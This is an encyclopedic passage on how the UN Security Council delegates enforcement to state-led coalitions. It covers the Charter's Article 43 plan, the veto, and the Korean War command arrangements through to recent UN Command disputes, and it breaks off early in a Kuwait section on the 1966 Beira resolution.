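# Security Council authorization of national coalitions in place of a UN army

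## The army the UN Charter planned and the coalitions used instead

The United Nations Charter, signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, forbids member states to use force against one another and makes the Security Council chiefly responsible for keeping the peace. The Council now has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat in 1991. The Charter's drafters intended member states to supply the Council with armed forces under treaties made in advance, but no government ever concluded such a treaty. Since 1950 the Council has instead passed resolutions authorizing states to use force that the Charter would otherwise forbid. A coalition of volunteer states then fights with its own troops under its own commanders, and one of those states,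 the lead state, usually supplies the commander and most of the force. This practice is called delegated enforcement.

### The plan of 1945

Chapter VII of the Charter (Articles 39 to 51) sets out a sequence of steps. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Charter does not define these terms. In *Recourse to Force*, the international lawyer Franck (2002) records that the great powers agreed in 1944, when they drafted the outline of the organization at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, to let the Council decide case by case, and he compares the Council at this stage to a jury. After the finding, the Council may either recommend measures or decide on them. Article 25 obliges every member to carry out the Council's decisions, but members need not follow its recommendations.

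Article 41 covers measures short of force, now usually called sanctions, such as halting trade, cutting rail, sea, air and radio links, and ending diplomatic relations. If the Council considers that these would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 lets it take "such action by air, sea, or land forces as may be necessary". The Council can therefore use force without trying sanctions first if it judges that they would be inadequate.

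The Council's forces were to come through Article 43, in which all members promise to make troops, assistance and facilities available to the Council "on its call". Special agreements would set the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and their general location, and each state would ratify its agreement under its own constitution. Article 45 adds air contingents for urgent use. The planned "UN army" was therefore a set of national units on standby, with no soldiers recruited by the UN itself.

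Before the Council calls on the forces of a state that has no seat on it, Article 44 requires it to invite that state to participate in the decisions about how those forces are used. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, reads this as a right to vote. Under Articles 46 and 47, a Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives, would help the Council plan operations and, under the Council, would have the strategic direction of the forces. The drafters left for later the question of who would command the forces in the field.

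Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of states to defend themselves and one another against armed attack until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Article 53 lets the Council use regional organizations for enforcement and forbids them to take enforcement action without its authorization, except against the enemy states of the Second World War. Until the Article 43 agreements came into force, Article 106 required the five powers to consult one another, and other members as the occasion required, about joint action on the organization's behalf. The drafters therefore foresaw a time when the strongest states would act for everyone, but they expected the five to act together and wanted the agreements negotiated "as soon as possible".

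The interval never ended, because the permanent members could not agree on what each state should contribute. In 1947 the Military Staff Committee reported to the Council that it had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in strength and composition because it feared that anything else would favour its Western rivals. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, with each state giving what its forces could best provide, and the United States argued that strict equality would make it harder to obtain anything from smaller states. Levin attributes the failure to Cold War politics but also cites a rival explanation, that governments did not want to surrender control of their armed forces. Later events give this second explanation some support. When Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed opening negotiations after the Cold War, Russia supported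 the idea, but the United States and the United Kingdom were reluctant.

Franck finds an earlier and odder failure at San Francisco, where delegates searched the draft Charter for weaknesses but never asked whether states would actually sign the Article 43 agreements, or what the Council should do if they did not. In December 1943 the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, had proposed a fallback in a memorandum to President Roosevelt. Members would contribute what they had promised beforehand or, "in the absence of such agreement, as the Executive Council may deem appropriate". Nobody raised this at San Francisco. The Council's later practice resembles Hull's proposal, but he would have made contribution a duty, while coalitions have consisted of volunteers since Resolution 84 placed a force under American command in Korea. Lawyers have argued ever since over whether Article 42 permits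 such coalitions without Article 43 troops.

The Military Staff Committee still exists. Its rules require a meeting at least every two weeks, it met 33 times in 2023, and since February 2024 all elected members of the Council have had a standing invitation to take part. It mostly gives informal advice on peacekeeping and has never helped the Council to command a force. Levin thinks that Articles 43 to 47 remain legally in force, and that the Council could still open negotiations by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed.

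### The veto

Article 27 gives each member of the Council one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes out of fifteen. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a vote against by any of the five defeats a resolution that the other fourteen support. Until 1965, when the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen, the threshold was seven. Even when the five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members to pass a resolution.

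Read literally, Article 27 would make a permanent member's abstention a veto, and Franck holds that the drafters intended this. In practice, the Council has not treated abstentions as vetoes, so a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to stop it can abstain, as China did in 1990 on the resolution that authorized force against Iraq. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on proposals for peaceful settlement. A permanent member may therefore vote on its own case under Chapter VII and veto enforcement against itself.

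A Security Council resolution can fail because a permanent member vetoes it or because it gets fewer than nine votes, and both happened on 30 October 2026. The votes concerned Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975 and where a UN peacekeeping mission had monitored a ceasefire since 1991. An American draft endorsing autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty won eleven votes, with three abstentions, but Russia vetoed it, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions, according to Lederer's (2026) Associated Press report, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The United States cast the vote against, but the draft would have failed anyway because it was six votes short of nine. The mission's mandate (the tasks,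 limits and duration that the Council had set for it) expired the next day.

The veto leaves a gap in enforcement. Johnstone, in *Revitalising UN Collective Security*, observes that the Council will never authorize military action against one of its five permanent members, whatever that state does. He nevertheless warns against treating the veto as the Charter's original sin. Without it, the great powers would not have joined and the United States Senate would not have ratified the treaty, and the founders believed that an organization without those powers would fail as the League of Nations had. On his account, the Council exists to enable the five to use force when they agree that peace requires it, and was never meant to restrain them.

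Johnstone counts 35 vetoes by Russia, 19 by the United States and 15 by China between January 1991 and December 2023. Since 2022 a veto has had a small political consequence, because the General Assembly must meet within ten working days to debate it. The Assembly can criticize the veto but cannot overturn it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes one such session, on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia had blocked a panel of experts on Iran sanctions.

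### Peacekeeping, authorized force and self-defence

Soldiers can serve abroad under different legal bases in a cause the Security Council supports. These are easy to confuse because the same countries, and sometimes the same units, may serve under each.

The UN itself runs peacekeeping missions through the Secretariat, its civil service under the Secretary-General, which manages forces that member states lend. Missions generally have the consent of the parties and do not use offensive force. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, which the UN improvised during the Cold War. The General Assembly authorized the first such force in the Suez crisis of 1956, and Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld placed peacekeeping in a "Chapter Six and a Half", between peaceful settlement and enforcement. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1962 that the UN had an implied power to conduct these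 missions. States lend the troops voluntarily and usually have no vote in the Security Council on their use. Levin notes that none of the seven largest contributors sat on the Council in July 2024.

States or regional organizations keep command of the forces they send under a Council authorization. The Council acts under Chapter VII, usually with the phrase "all necessary means", and usually authorizes any state that notifies the Secretary-General rather than choosing the participants. The resolution must draw on that chapter's powers, but Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) concludes from the Council's practice that it need not mention the chapter by name. States may also decline to take part, since in every case up to the time of Franck's book the Council had only "called on" or "authorized" states to fight and had never ordered them to. The number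 of such operations depends on the definition. Levin counts three cases of full enforcement, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, and treats the coalition that the Council authorized for Haiti in 2023 as something milder.

Coalitions and UN forces can have similar powers to use force, but they differ in who commands them. In Somalia in 1992, the Council authorized a task force of 37,000, mostly Americans under American command. The mission that succeeded it had 30,000 military personnel and also had enforcement powers, but the Council put it under the control of the Secretary-General.

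Under Article 51, a state under armed attack may fight back and others may help it without the Council's permission, provided that they report to the Council at once. Johnstone applies this to Ukraine, arguing that the threat of a Russian veto was not what stopped the United States and its allies from defending the country with their own troops, because Article 51 already allowed them to. A war can rest on both self-defence and Council authorization. A minority of scholars treat coalitions as exercising collective self-defence even when the Council has authorized them. Franck rejects this for Kuwait because the Council had acknowledged the right of self-defence almost four months before it authorized force, so the later resolution must have added something.

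### Authority without troops, troops without authority

The Security Council can make the use of force lawful but has no army of its own. Some states have capable armies, but the Charter forbids them to use force without the Council's authorization unless they are defending themselves or another state under attack. Under delegation, states provide the troops in exchange for that authorization.

The Council gains an army that it does not have to recruit, equip or pay for, and the lead state supplies a headquarters that is already working. The Council also remains the body whose permission counts, and Franck credits the practice with saving the Charter's security system from collapse. The lead state gains permission to use force, along with other support from the Council. Participation may be voluntary, but the Council can phrase its demands on the target as binding obligations, and in 1991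 it also set the terms on which the war against Iraq ended. Governments that would hesitate to join one country's war may join one that the Council has approved.

The interests of the Council and the lead state diverge soon after the vote. The Council has agreed on a particular task, often in vague terms because these make it easier to get the nine votes a resolution needs. The lead state volunteered for its own reasons, and its aims may go beyond the task or fall short of it. The Council relies on what the lead state's commanders choose to report from the ground, and it cannot dismiss them because it did not appoint them. It also cannot make any state send troops, so a crisis in which no capable state has a stake may get no force at all.

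The Council can struggle to end a coalition's authorization because the lead state is often a permanent member, which helps write the mandate and can then veto any attempt to withdraw it. If the resolution has no end date, that state has a reverse veto, meaning it can keep the authorization alive against the wishes of the other fourteen members. A sunset clause ends the authorization on a fixed date unless the Council renews it. This puts the burden on those who want to continue, as happened with the Western Sahara mission when its end date arrived.

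The 1945 plan also privileged the strongest states, giving them a veto and putting their chiefs of staff in charge of strategy, but it required all five powers to agree at each stage. When the Council delegates an operation to a coalition, the five need to agree, or at least not object, only once, and a single state may then largely control the operation.

### Control, accountability and dominance

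Three tests help to compare operations. Control is about who chooses a force's commander, targets and timing. Accountability is about who answers for harm, whether through an investigation, an apology, compensation or a trial. Dominance is how far the strongest states decide whether an operation happens, how it proceeds and when it stops. A force can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, the families of people killed by mistake may have nobody to sue even if the army was disciplined and had a clear chain of command.

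Five questions turn these tests into something that the record of a particular operation can answer.

1. **Who started it?** Under the Charter's plan the Council would find a threat and then call up troops. A coalition may reverse the order, with the lead state assembling its forces first and seeking a resolution afterwards.
2. **Who commanded it?** The plan gave strategic direction to the Military Staff Committee, under the Council. With a coalition, the thing to look for is any point at which somebody outside the lead state could change an order.
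3. **Who received reports?** Article 54 requires that the Council be kept "fully informed" of what regional bodies do. Other coalitions report as their resolutions require, which can mean often and in detail or hardly ever.
4. **Who decided it was over?** The answer depends on whether the mandate had an end date, and on whether the state that wanted to continue, or to leave early, could do so without asking.
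5. **Who answered for harm?** Here the plan of 1945 offers no standard to hold coalitions to. Article 43 lists what the agreements with member states should cover, from the types of forces to their general location, and compensation for people whom those forces injure is not on the list. Article 105 gives the UN itself the immunities necessary for its purposes.

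## Korea, 1950–1953: a United Nations war under American command

The first operation of this kind followed North Korea's attack on 25 June 1950 across the 38th parallel, where American and Soviet forces had divided the former Japanese colony in 1945. About 89,000 attackers faced 38,000 South Korean soldiers near the frontier. The General Assembly had already recognized the government in Seoul as the only lawful one in Korea, and a UN commission was observing there. Secretary-General Trygve Lie convened the Security Council that afternoon. Within twelve days the Council had adopted three resolutions, and the United States commanded a multinational force authorized to fly the UN flag.

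### Resolutions 82, 83 and 84

In Resolution 82, adopted on the day of the invasion, the Council determined that the attack was a breach of the peace and called for an immediate end to the fighting and a North Korean withdrawal to the 38th parallel. The resolution asked all members to "render every assistance to the United Nations" in carrying it out, but did not mention military force. Nine members voted in favour, Yugoslavia abstained and the Soviet Union was absent.

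Resolution 83 followed on 27 June, after the UN commission had reported that North Korea was ignoring the first resolution. It recommended that members give South Korea whatever help it needed to drive back the attack and to restore peace and security "in the area". Seven members voted for it, Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not take part.

Resolution 84, of 7 July, dealt with command. The text in the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 7 July 1950* (1950) has six operative paragraphs, and the first two only welcome and note the help that governments had offered. In the other four, the Council:

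- recommended that members make their forces "available to a unified command under the United States of America";
- asked the United States "to designate the commander of such forces";
- authorized the command "at its discretion to use the United Nations flag" in operations against North Korean forces, alongside national flags;
- asked the United States for reports "as appropriate" on what the command did.

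Seven members voted for Resolution 84 and none against, with Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstaining. The Council set no end date, did not define when the task would be complete, and reserved no power to replace the commander. It used the verb "authorizes" only to let the command fly the UN flag, and only in operations against North Korean forces. On 27 June President Harry Truman had also sent the American Seventh Fleet into the strait between Taiwan and mainland China, and several governments that supported South Korea did not want the UN involved in the Chinese civil war.

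### Why the Council only recommended

Before the vote on Resolution 84, the British delegate, Sir Gladwyn Jebb, explained why the Council would only "recommend" action, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *476th Meeting* (1950). If governments had concluded the agreements foreseen in Article 43, he said, the Council would no doubt have acted under Article 42. Without them it could act only under Article 39, which lets it recommend measures to individual members. Jebb concluded that neither the UN nor the Council could appoint a UN commander, and that the Council could at most recommend that one of its members designate a commander for the forces that others had offered. He described the Council's function as "not an operative one" and saw no real need, at least for the time being, for new machinery to supervise the war.

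The Security Council had no troops of its own and could not order any to fight, but it could have attached conditions to its recommendation. Article 39 did not prevent it from asking for a supervisory committee, a time limit or consultation before a change of war aims. A government that accepted the UN's flag and endorsement could have accepted those conditions too. The Council left them out because the United States did not want them and its allies did not insist.

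### The absent Soviet delegate

The Soviet Union had boycotted the Council since January 1950 because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat after losing the mainland to the Communists. If a Soviet delegate had been present, he would almost certainly have vetoed all three resolutions.

The Soviet government argued that the resolutions were invalid anyway. In a cable of 29 June it said that Resolution 83 had received only six valid votes, because the seventh came from the Nationalist delegate, and that two permanent members, the Soviet Union and China, had been absent. The complaint about numbers had some force, because Resolutions 83 and 84 each received exactly seven votes, the minimum at the time, and one of those was China's (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 84 (1950)*, 1950). If the Communist government had held the seat, both would have failed even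 without a Soviet veto.

The Cuban delegate answered the second objection on 7 July by pointing to the Council's practice on abstentions, which he said the Soviet Union had often accepted. Strictly, that practice concerned members who were present and chose not to vote. Defenders of the resolutions have a better argument in Article 28 of the Charter, which requires every member of the Council to be represented at all times. On this view, a state cannot gain a veto by breaking that duty. The question never went to a court, and governments that wanted to help South Korea treated the resolutions as valid.

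On 31 July the Council adopted Resolution 85, which made the Unified Command responsible for deciding what relief South Korean civilians needed and how to supply it. The Secretary-General was to pass offers of aid to the command. The next day the Soviet delegate returned, and the Council could no longer direct the war in any way Moscow opposed. Supporters of the war turned to the General Assembly, which in November adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution so that it could recommend action when a veto blocked the Council.

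### American orders and Council votes

Truman's decisions and the Council's votes came so close together that both sides of the later argument could cite the timing as evidence. On 25 June Truman ordered General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Far East, to send ammunition to South Korea. The following evening Truman decided to commit air and naval forces, and announced this around midday on 27 June. The Council adopted Resolution 83 late that night. Truman committed ground troops on 30 June.

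Truman's air and naval order came some hours before the Council recommended military help. He relied on the appeal in Resolution 82 for "every assistance", a weak basis for military action because the resolution was about a ceasefire. The French delegate, Jean Chauvel, told the Council on 7 July that the United States had taken the first steps immediately necessary "to give effect to the will of the Council". In July 1950 the Department of State Bulletin went further and presented all American action in Korea as taken under the UN's aegis. It also stressed that the Council had acted within 20 hours of the first official word of the invasion reaching Washington.

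The order of events matters less for the war's legality than as evidence of American dominance. Truman was ready to fight before he had the Council's recommendation, and it is hard to believe that he would have recalled the aircraft if the vote had failed. But he committed ground troops, which turned the intervention into a three-year war, after Resolution 83.

American officials also prepared the text that put the United States in command. On 4 July Secretary of State Dean Acheson cabled the American mission at the UN that his department was sending a revised draft of what became Resolution 84. He thought it "desirable for some other friendly member" to introduce the draft because it would give the United States the command. In the cable, published as the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Mission*, he added that the Department of Defense had informally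 cleared the wording and that talks with other delegations had to remain tentative until it gave formal clearance. Britain and France introduced the resolution three days later. Jebb apologized to the Council for the short notice and admitted that some members could not have seen certain phrases in the latest version.

### Lie's committee

Lie wanted the UN to help run the war. On 3 July he proposed a Committee on Coordination for the Assistance of Korea to coordinate the whole operation at the highest level and strengthen its legitimacy. *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, a collection of papers on multinational operations, reports that the committee would have consisted of South Korea and the countries contributing troops, that Britain, France and Norway apparently liked the idea, and that the United States strongly rejected it.

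Acheson's refusal, cabled a day after Lie's proposal, was more tactical. He would "much prefer" a resolution that ended with the paragraph on reports. If pressure for a committee became strong, the mission could offer two further paragraphs creating one, to "stave off less desirable proposals". He understood Lie's list of members to be the United States, Britain, France, India and Norway, and he wanted a Latin American member, preferably Cuba, in place of Norway. He had no objection to Lie serving as the committee's rapporteur. According to a note to the published cable, this arrangement was attractive because it would have kept Constantin Zinchenko, the Soviet official who headed the UN's Security Council department, away from the committee's administration.

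The pressure for a committee never became strong enough, and none of Resolution 84's six paragraphs created one. Britain and France had apparently favoured a committee on 3 July, but the text they sponsored on 7 July did not include one, and Jebb told the Council that it did not need one. With American troops already retreating in Korea, neither government was likely to delay the command arrangements.

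Truman appointed MacArthur to the command the next day and, in a statement published by the Truman Library (1950), presented the appointment as his response to the Council's recommendation. Each participating country could send a liaison section of no more than three people to MacArthur's headquarters, where his staff coordinated the sections' work, according to Defense Media Network's *The Coalition War*. The historian Max Hastings, quoted in that article, attributed American control to the overwhelming share of the burden that the United States was carrying.

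### Who supplied the forces

By 1 September 1950 the combined forces numbered about 180,000, of whom 92,000 were South Korean and most of the rest were American. The British brigade that landed at the end of August, the first ground unit from a third country, had 1,600 men.

Eventually 22 countries sent military or medical personnel, but their contributions were very unequal. In the breakdown that scholars usually cite, the United States supplied about 50% of the ground forces, 86% of the naval forces and 93% of the air forces, and South Korea supplied about 40%, 7% and 6%. All the other contributors together supplied roughly 10%, 7% and 1%. The exact shares varied over the war. A government that had sent one battalion could not threaten to cripple the operation by withdrawing it, though its departure would have embarrassed Washington.

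South Korea had far more soldiers in the war than any of these allies and gave up more control over them. It was not a UN member, so Resolution 84 was not addressed to it. On 15 July President Syngman Rhee assigned MacArthur command of all South Korean forces for as long as "the present state of hostilities" continued, which put every large formation on the UN side under MacArthur's command.

Troops remained subject to the laws of their own countries. An American court of appeals later held that the US military code still applied to American soldiers in Korea even though they had fought under the UN flag. The UN had no courts or disciplinary system for the force.

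### Crossing the 38th parallel

In September 1950 MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, and by the end of the month the invaders were retreating throughout the South. His forces had repelled the attack, as Resolution 83 recommended. The resolution also recommended restoring peace and security "in the area", which could mean either stopping at the 38th parallel or destroying the North Korean state.

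The allies had tried to leave the decision to cross the 38th parallel to the UN. On 1 September 1950, American, British and French officials agreed that UN troops should not advance beyond it "without prior U.N. direction". The agreement, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Courses of Action in Korea*, made an exception for tactical operations that supported fighting south of the line. The officials also accepted that circumstances, especially the state of the North Korean army, might change the decision.

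With the Soviet delegate back in the Council, only the General Assembly could give that direction. Britain drafted the resolution. One clause, suggested by the British Solicitor-General, said UN forces would stay in the North only so far as necessary to achieve the resolution's aims of stability throughout Korea and a unified government chosen through elections. A U.S. State Department record of the discussions, which reports the views of Assistant Secretary Dean Rusk, describes this clause as "particularly clever". The Assembly adopted the resolution, which did not mention the 38th parallel, on 7 October by 47 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions.

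On 27 September, before the Assembly voted, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had already authorized MacArthur to operate north of the 38th parallel, provided that no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered North Korea or threatened to enter. South Korean troops crossed at the beginning of October, days before the vote. American divisions waited until about the time of the vote, which suggests that Washington valued the Assembly's endorsement, but their orders did not depend on it.

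China had warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. India abstained in the General Assembly vote of 7 October, and Washington dismissed the warning. Chinese troops entered Korea that month, and in late November they drove the UN forces south in one of the longest retreats in American history.

The Assembly's resolution also created an interim committee to "consult with and advise" the Unified Command until a new UN commission reached Korea. It resembled what Lie had proposed in July, but it could only advise. On 12 October the committee recommended that the command take provisional charge of civil administration in the North, which kept Rhee from extending his government there, as he wanted. The committee had no say over how far north the armies went or how fast. Even the Joint Chiefs had difficulty controlling the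 advance. They had told MacArthur to use only South Korean troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders, and when he ordered all his forces forward on 24 October, they questioned the order and then let it stand.

The allies had more success in keeping the war inside Korea. In November the State Department asked several governments with forces there whether American aircraft might pursue enemy planes a short distance into China. They objected, and Washington dropped the idea.

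### Atomic weapons and Attlee's visit

At a press conference on 30 November 1950, during the Chinese offensive, Truman said that the use of the atomic bomb had always been under active consideration, and then that the military commander in the field would have charge of the use of weapons. Reporters took this to mean that MacArthur might decide whether to use the bomb. The White House clarified the same day that by law only the President could authorize its use and that he had not done so.

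Alarm in London brought the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, to Washington within days, and he met Truman from 4 to 8 December. In private Truman told Attlee that he would not use the bomb without consulting him. Truman's advisers objected to putting this in writing because they thought the President could not bind himself in this way, and the promise was removed from the draft communiqué. The final communiqué recorded Truman's hope that world conditions would never call for the bomb, and his desire to keep the Prime Minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

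Attlee returned home with reassurance about the atomic bomb but no veto over its use. He also failed to persuade Truman to make concessions on Taiwan or China's UN seat in exchange for a ceasefire. Historians disagree about how much his visit changed, since Truman had strong reasons of his own to avoid using the bomb, including the small American stockpile and the risk of war with the Soviet Union. Britain's access to Truman owed more to its importance as an ally in Europe than to its brigades in Korea or Resolution 84. Smaller contributors had to rely mainly on State Department briefings for their ambassadors in Washington.

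### MacArthur's dismissal

MacArthur wanted to widen the war by attacking China, and Truman did not. In March 1951, with UN forces again near the 38th parallel, the administration drafted an offer to negotiate and consulted the countries that had troops in Korea. On 24 March MacArthur issued his own statement, which taunted the Chinese about their weakness and hinted at attacks on their territory. Truman abandoned the initiative. On 5 April a Republican leader read to the House of Representatives a letter in which MacArthur endorsed using Chinese Nationalist troops. Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April and replaced him with General Matthew Ridgway.

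Allied governments had complained about MacArthur for months and were relieved when he was dismissed, but neither they nor the Security Council took part in the decision. Resolution 84 had asked the United States to choose a commander, and Washington took that request to include the power to remove him. The U.S. State Department's *Draft of a Proposed Communication by President Truman*, a draft report to Lie dated 9 April, presents Truman as head of "the Government requested by the United Nations to act as the Unified Command". On this understanding, the Unified Command was the United States government, which employed MacArthur.

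MacArthur's dismissal is the clearest example in the war of a commander being held accountable. Civilian control worked, but only one government exercised it. The main public inquiry into his conduct took place in the United States Senate, where two committees heard witnesses for almost two months. The Security Council received regular reports from the command but held no comparable inquiry. On 28 July 1950, at one of the few Council meetings to discuss a report, the French delegate thanked the United States for its first account and praised the "authority" with which the command was doing its work.

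### The armistice talks

Talks began on 10 July 1951 and lasted two years. Military officers negotiated for both sides, so the UN's chief negotiator was an American admiral, C. Turner Joy, who took instructions from Ridgway and Washington. The opening delegation had four Americans, one South Korean and nobody from the other countries that had sent troops. That autumn the Soviet Union asked the General Assembly to call for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops, in a proposal that also condemned the "Atlantic bloc", according to the Yearbook of the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions*. The substantive bargaining continued at the front.

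Both sides soon accepted that the line of contact would be the new boundary. From early 1952 the main dispute was over prisoners. China and North Korea wanted all of theirs back, and Truman refused to return men who did not want to go. The allies influenced the terms on this issue. In November 1952 India proposed that a commission of neutral states take custody of the reluctant prisoners. Acheson disliked parts of the plan, but Britain and Canada supported it, and the United States voted for an amended version that the Assembly adopted on 3 December. China and the Soviet Union rejected it at first. In May 1953 the new Eisenhower administration put forward harder terms, and allied governments protested. The administration revised them within two weeks, and the agreement on prisoners in June closely resembled the Indian plan, with India chairing the commission.

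The allies had much less influence over operations during the talks. In June 1952 American aircraft bombed hydroelectric plants along the Yalu River, on the border with China, partly to put pressure on the negotiators. Britain's defence minister had just visited the UN Command's headquarters, but nobody had told him about the plan. After an angry debate in the House of Commons, Acheson expressed regret, and a British officer became a deputy chief of staff at the command.

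South Korea had the most disruptive influence. Rhee wanted to keep fighting until Korea was unified, and on 18 June 1953 his guards released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners who did not want to return, which nearly wrecked the agreement. He never signed the armistice, but he agreed not to obstruct it in return for a defence treaty with the United States and a large aid programme.

The commanders of the UN Command, the North Korean army and the Chinese forces signed the armistice on 27 July 1953. The Council had not set terms for ending the war and did not vote on the armistice. The General Assembly noted it "with approval" a month later.

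### Collective defence or an American war

Supporters of the operation compare it with the 1930s. On 7 July 1950 the Chinese Nationalist delegate, Tingfu Tsiang, reminded the Council that Japan had begun its war against China exactly thirteen years earlier, and that the League of Nations had done nothing effective to help. In Korea, many governments sent aid to a small state under attack, and the state survived roughly within its old borders. South Korea's right to that help was a little less certain than it looks, because Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack on a UN member, and South Korea did not join until 1991. Most lawyers think that non-members have the same right of self-defence under customary law, but a resolution meant that governments with doubts did not have to settle the question.

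Critics see an American war with a UN label. The United States acted before Resolution 83, wrote the first drafts of Resolution 84, chose and dismissed the commander, and negotiated the end of the fighting. The Council's part in controlling the war was limited to receiving reports. Even the legal basis depended on the Soviet mistake of boycotting the Council, which makes Korea poor evidence that the Charter's system could work when the great powers disagreed.

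The UN resolutions probably did not determine whether the United States would fight, because Truman had already decided that, and they hardly affected operations in Korea. They did give other governments a reason to expect consultation, and that expectation influenced decisions about the prisoners and about whether to extend the war to China. Allies had the most influence when several of them objected together to something Washington could do without.

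The UN's endorsement could also widen the war. In October 1950, 47 governments in the General Assembly approved the attempt to unify Korea, which was the gravest error of the war. Britain, the ally most worried about a war with China, drafted the resolution. Allied participation therefore does not guarantee restraint.

### The UN Command since 1953

The UN Command still exists, led by an American general, Xavier Brunson. He also heads the American forces in South Korea and the Combined Forces Command, the joint headquarters that would direct South Korean and American troops in a war. Since 2018 the UN Command's deputy commanders have come from Canada, Australia and Britain, which gives allies a more senior position than they had through their liaison sections in 1950.

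The UN does not regard the command as one of its organs. In 1994 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wrote to North Korea's foreign minister that the Council "did not establish the unified command as a subsidiary organ under its control". It had only recommended the creation of a command under American authority, he wrote, so dissolving it was a matter for the United States government. In 1975 the General Assembly had expressed the hope that the command would be dissolved by January 1976, but it was not. Resolution 84 has no sunset clause, and on Boutros-Ghali's reading the United States has more power than a reverse veto would give it, because it can keep the command in place without having to block a vote in the Council.

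The United Nations Command takes its direction from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff (Yi 2026, *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps*). Its armistice secretariat lists reports to the Security Council among its duties, but people familiar with the command told Yi that the command was not obliged to report a particular violation. In 2011 the command's report on North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island became an official UN document because the United States asked for it to be circulated.

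Most of the recent disputes concern the demilitarized zone, a strip four kilometres wide that separates the two Koreas. The armistice made the UN commander responsible for civil administration in the southern half, and anyone entering it, including the South Korean president, needs the command's approval. In late 2025 the command refused to let a senior South Korean security official, Kim Hyun-jong, visit a site where soldiers were recovering remains from the war. Seo (2026) reports in *Why has control over DMZ access become such a point of contention* that the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, disclosed the refusal and complained that Kim had been kept off "our own land". Command officials later said that an explosion had injured a soldier in the zone around that time, and that they had escorted Kim to another site two weeks afterwards.

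Members of South Korea's ruling party had proposed laws that would let the government approve civilian visits to the Demilitarized Zone for peaceful purposes. In January 2026, UN Command officials said that the bills were "completely at odds" with the armistice and that passing them would amount to South Korea leaving it. They accepted that the southern half of the zone was South Korean territory but argued that jurisdiction was a separate question. South Korea's Unification Ministry supported the bills, while the Defence and Foreign Ministries raised concerns (Seo, 2026, *UNC officials blast proposed DMZ access bills as 'completely at odds'*).

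The command has both disputed and supported South Korean claims that the North violated the armistice. In June 2026 it disputed Seoul's claim that new North Korean border fencing was a violation (Bahk, 2026, *UNC, S. Korean gov't clash over NK's border activity*). Three months later the two agreed that the North had broken the armistice. A mine had seriously injured three South Korean soldiers on 21 September, and a joint investigation found that North Korea had laid mines south of the demarcation line. North Korea denied involvement (Bahk, 2026, *UNC confirms armistice violation as military demands NK apology*). South Korea's foreign minister said his government was considering whether to seek a Security Council resolution or statement, send a letter, or leave the matter alone.

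Brunson reopened the argument over territory on 14 October, when he told a conference in Washington that, from the UN Command's perspective, South Korea "begins at the southern boundary fence" of the Demilitarized Zone. According to Bahk's *S. Korea conveys concerns to US over USFK commander's DMZ remarks* (2026), Seoul conveyed its concerns to Washington, and the command replied that its armistice duties did not alter South Korea's sovereignty. The ruling party demanded a retraction and an apology. The Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea demands apology for Brunson's remarks* (2026) adds that the US Department of Defense had reportedly reprimanded Brunson.

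The same speech touched on the command authority that Rhee gave away in 1950. The two governments moved it from the UN Command to the Combined Forces Command in 1978. South Korea regained peacetime control of its forces in 1994, though an American general would still command them in wartime. Seoul wants to complete the transfer by 2028, but Brunson said that "conditions have changed", citing threats such as North Korea's missiles. The South Korean defence ministry objected to "shifting goalposts", as The Straits Times' *DMZ dispute exposes deeper fault lines in US-South Korea alliance* reports. In December 2026 Brunson repeated that the transfer would happen only once the allies had met the agreed conditions, according to The Korea Times' *Allies train for possible Chinese, Russian intervention in Korean Peninsula conflict* (2026). The process has three stages, and the second has yet to be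 verified.

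## Kuwait, 1990–1991: Resolution 678 and the war it authorized

For forty years after Korea, the Security Council did not authorize another coalition to fight a war. During the Cold War, the United States or the Soviet Union would have vetoed force against its own allies, and most conflicts involved an ally of one or the other. The Council took one clear step towards delegating enforcement in that period, when it let Britain stop oil tankers off the coast of Africa.

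### Oil tankers off Beira, 1966

In November 1965 the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence without Britain's consent. The Council called on states to break off economic relations and stop supplying oil. Rhodesia was landlocked and received its oil by pipeline from Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. In April 1966 the tanker Joanna V reached Beira and a second tanker was approaching. British warships were already in the area, but a navy generally has no right to stop another country's merchant ships on the high seas, so Britain asked the Council for permission.

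The UN Security Council's *Resolution 221 (1966)* is unusually specific. The Council determined that the expected deliveries of oil for Rhodesia were a threat to the peace. It called on Britain to prevent tankers carrying that oil from arriving at Beira, "by the use of force if necessary", and empowered it to detain the tanker Joanna V if it left Beira after unloading there. Ten members voted in favour and none against. France and the Soviet Union, both permanent members, abstained, as did Bulgaria, Mali and Uruguay.

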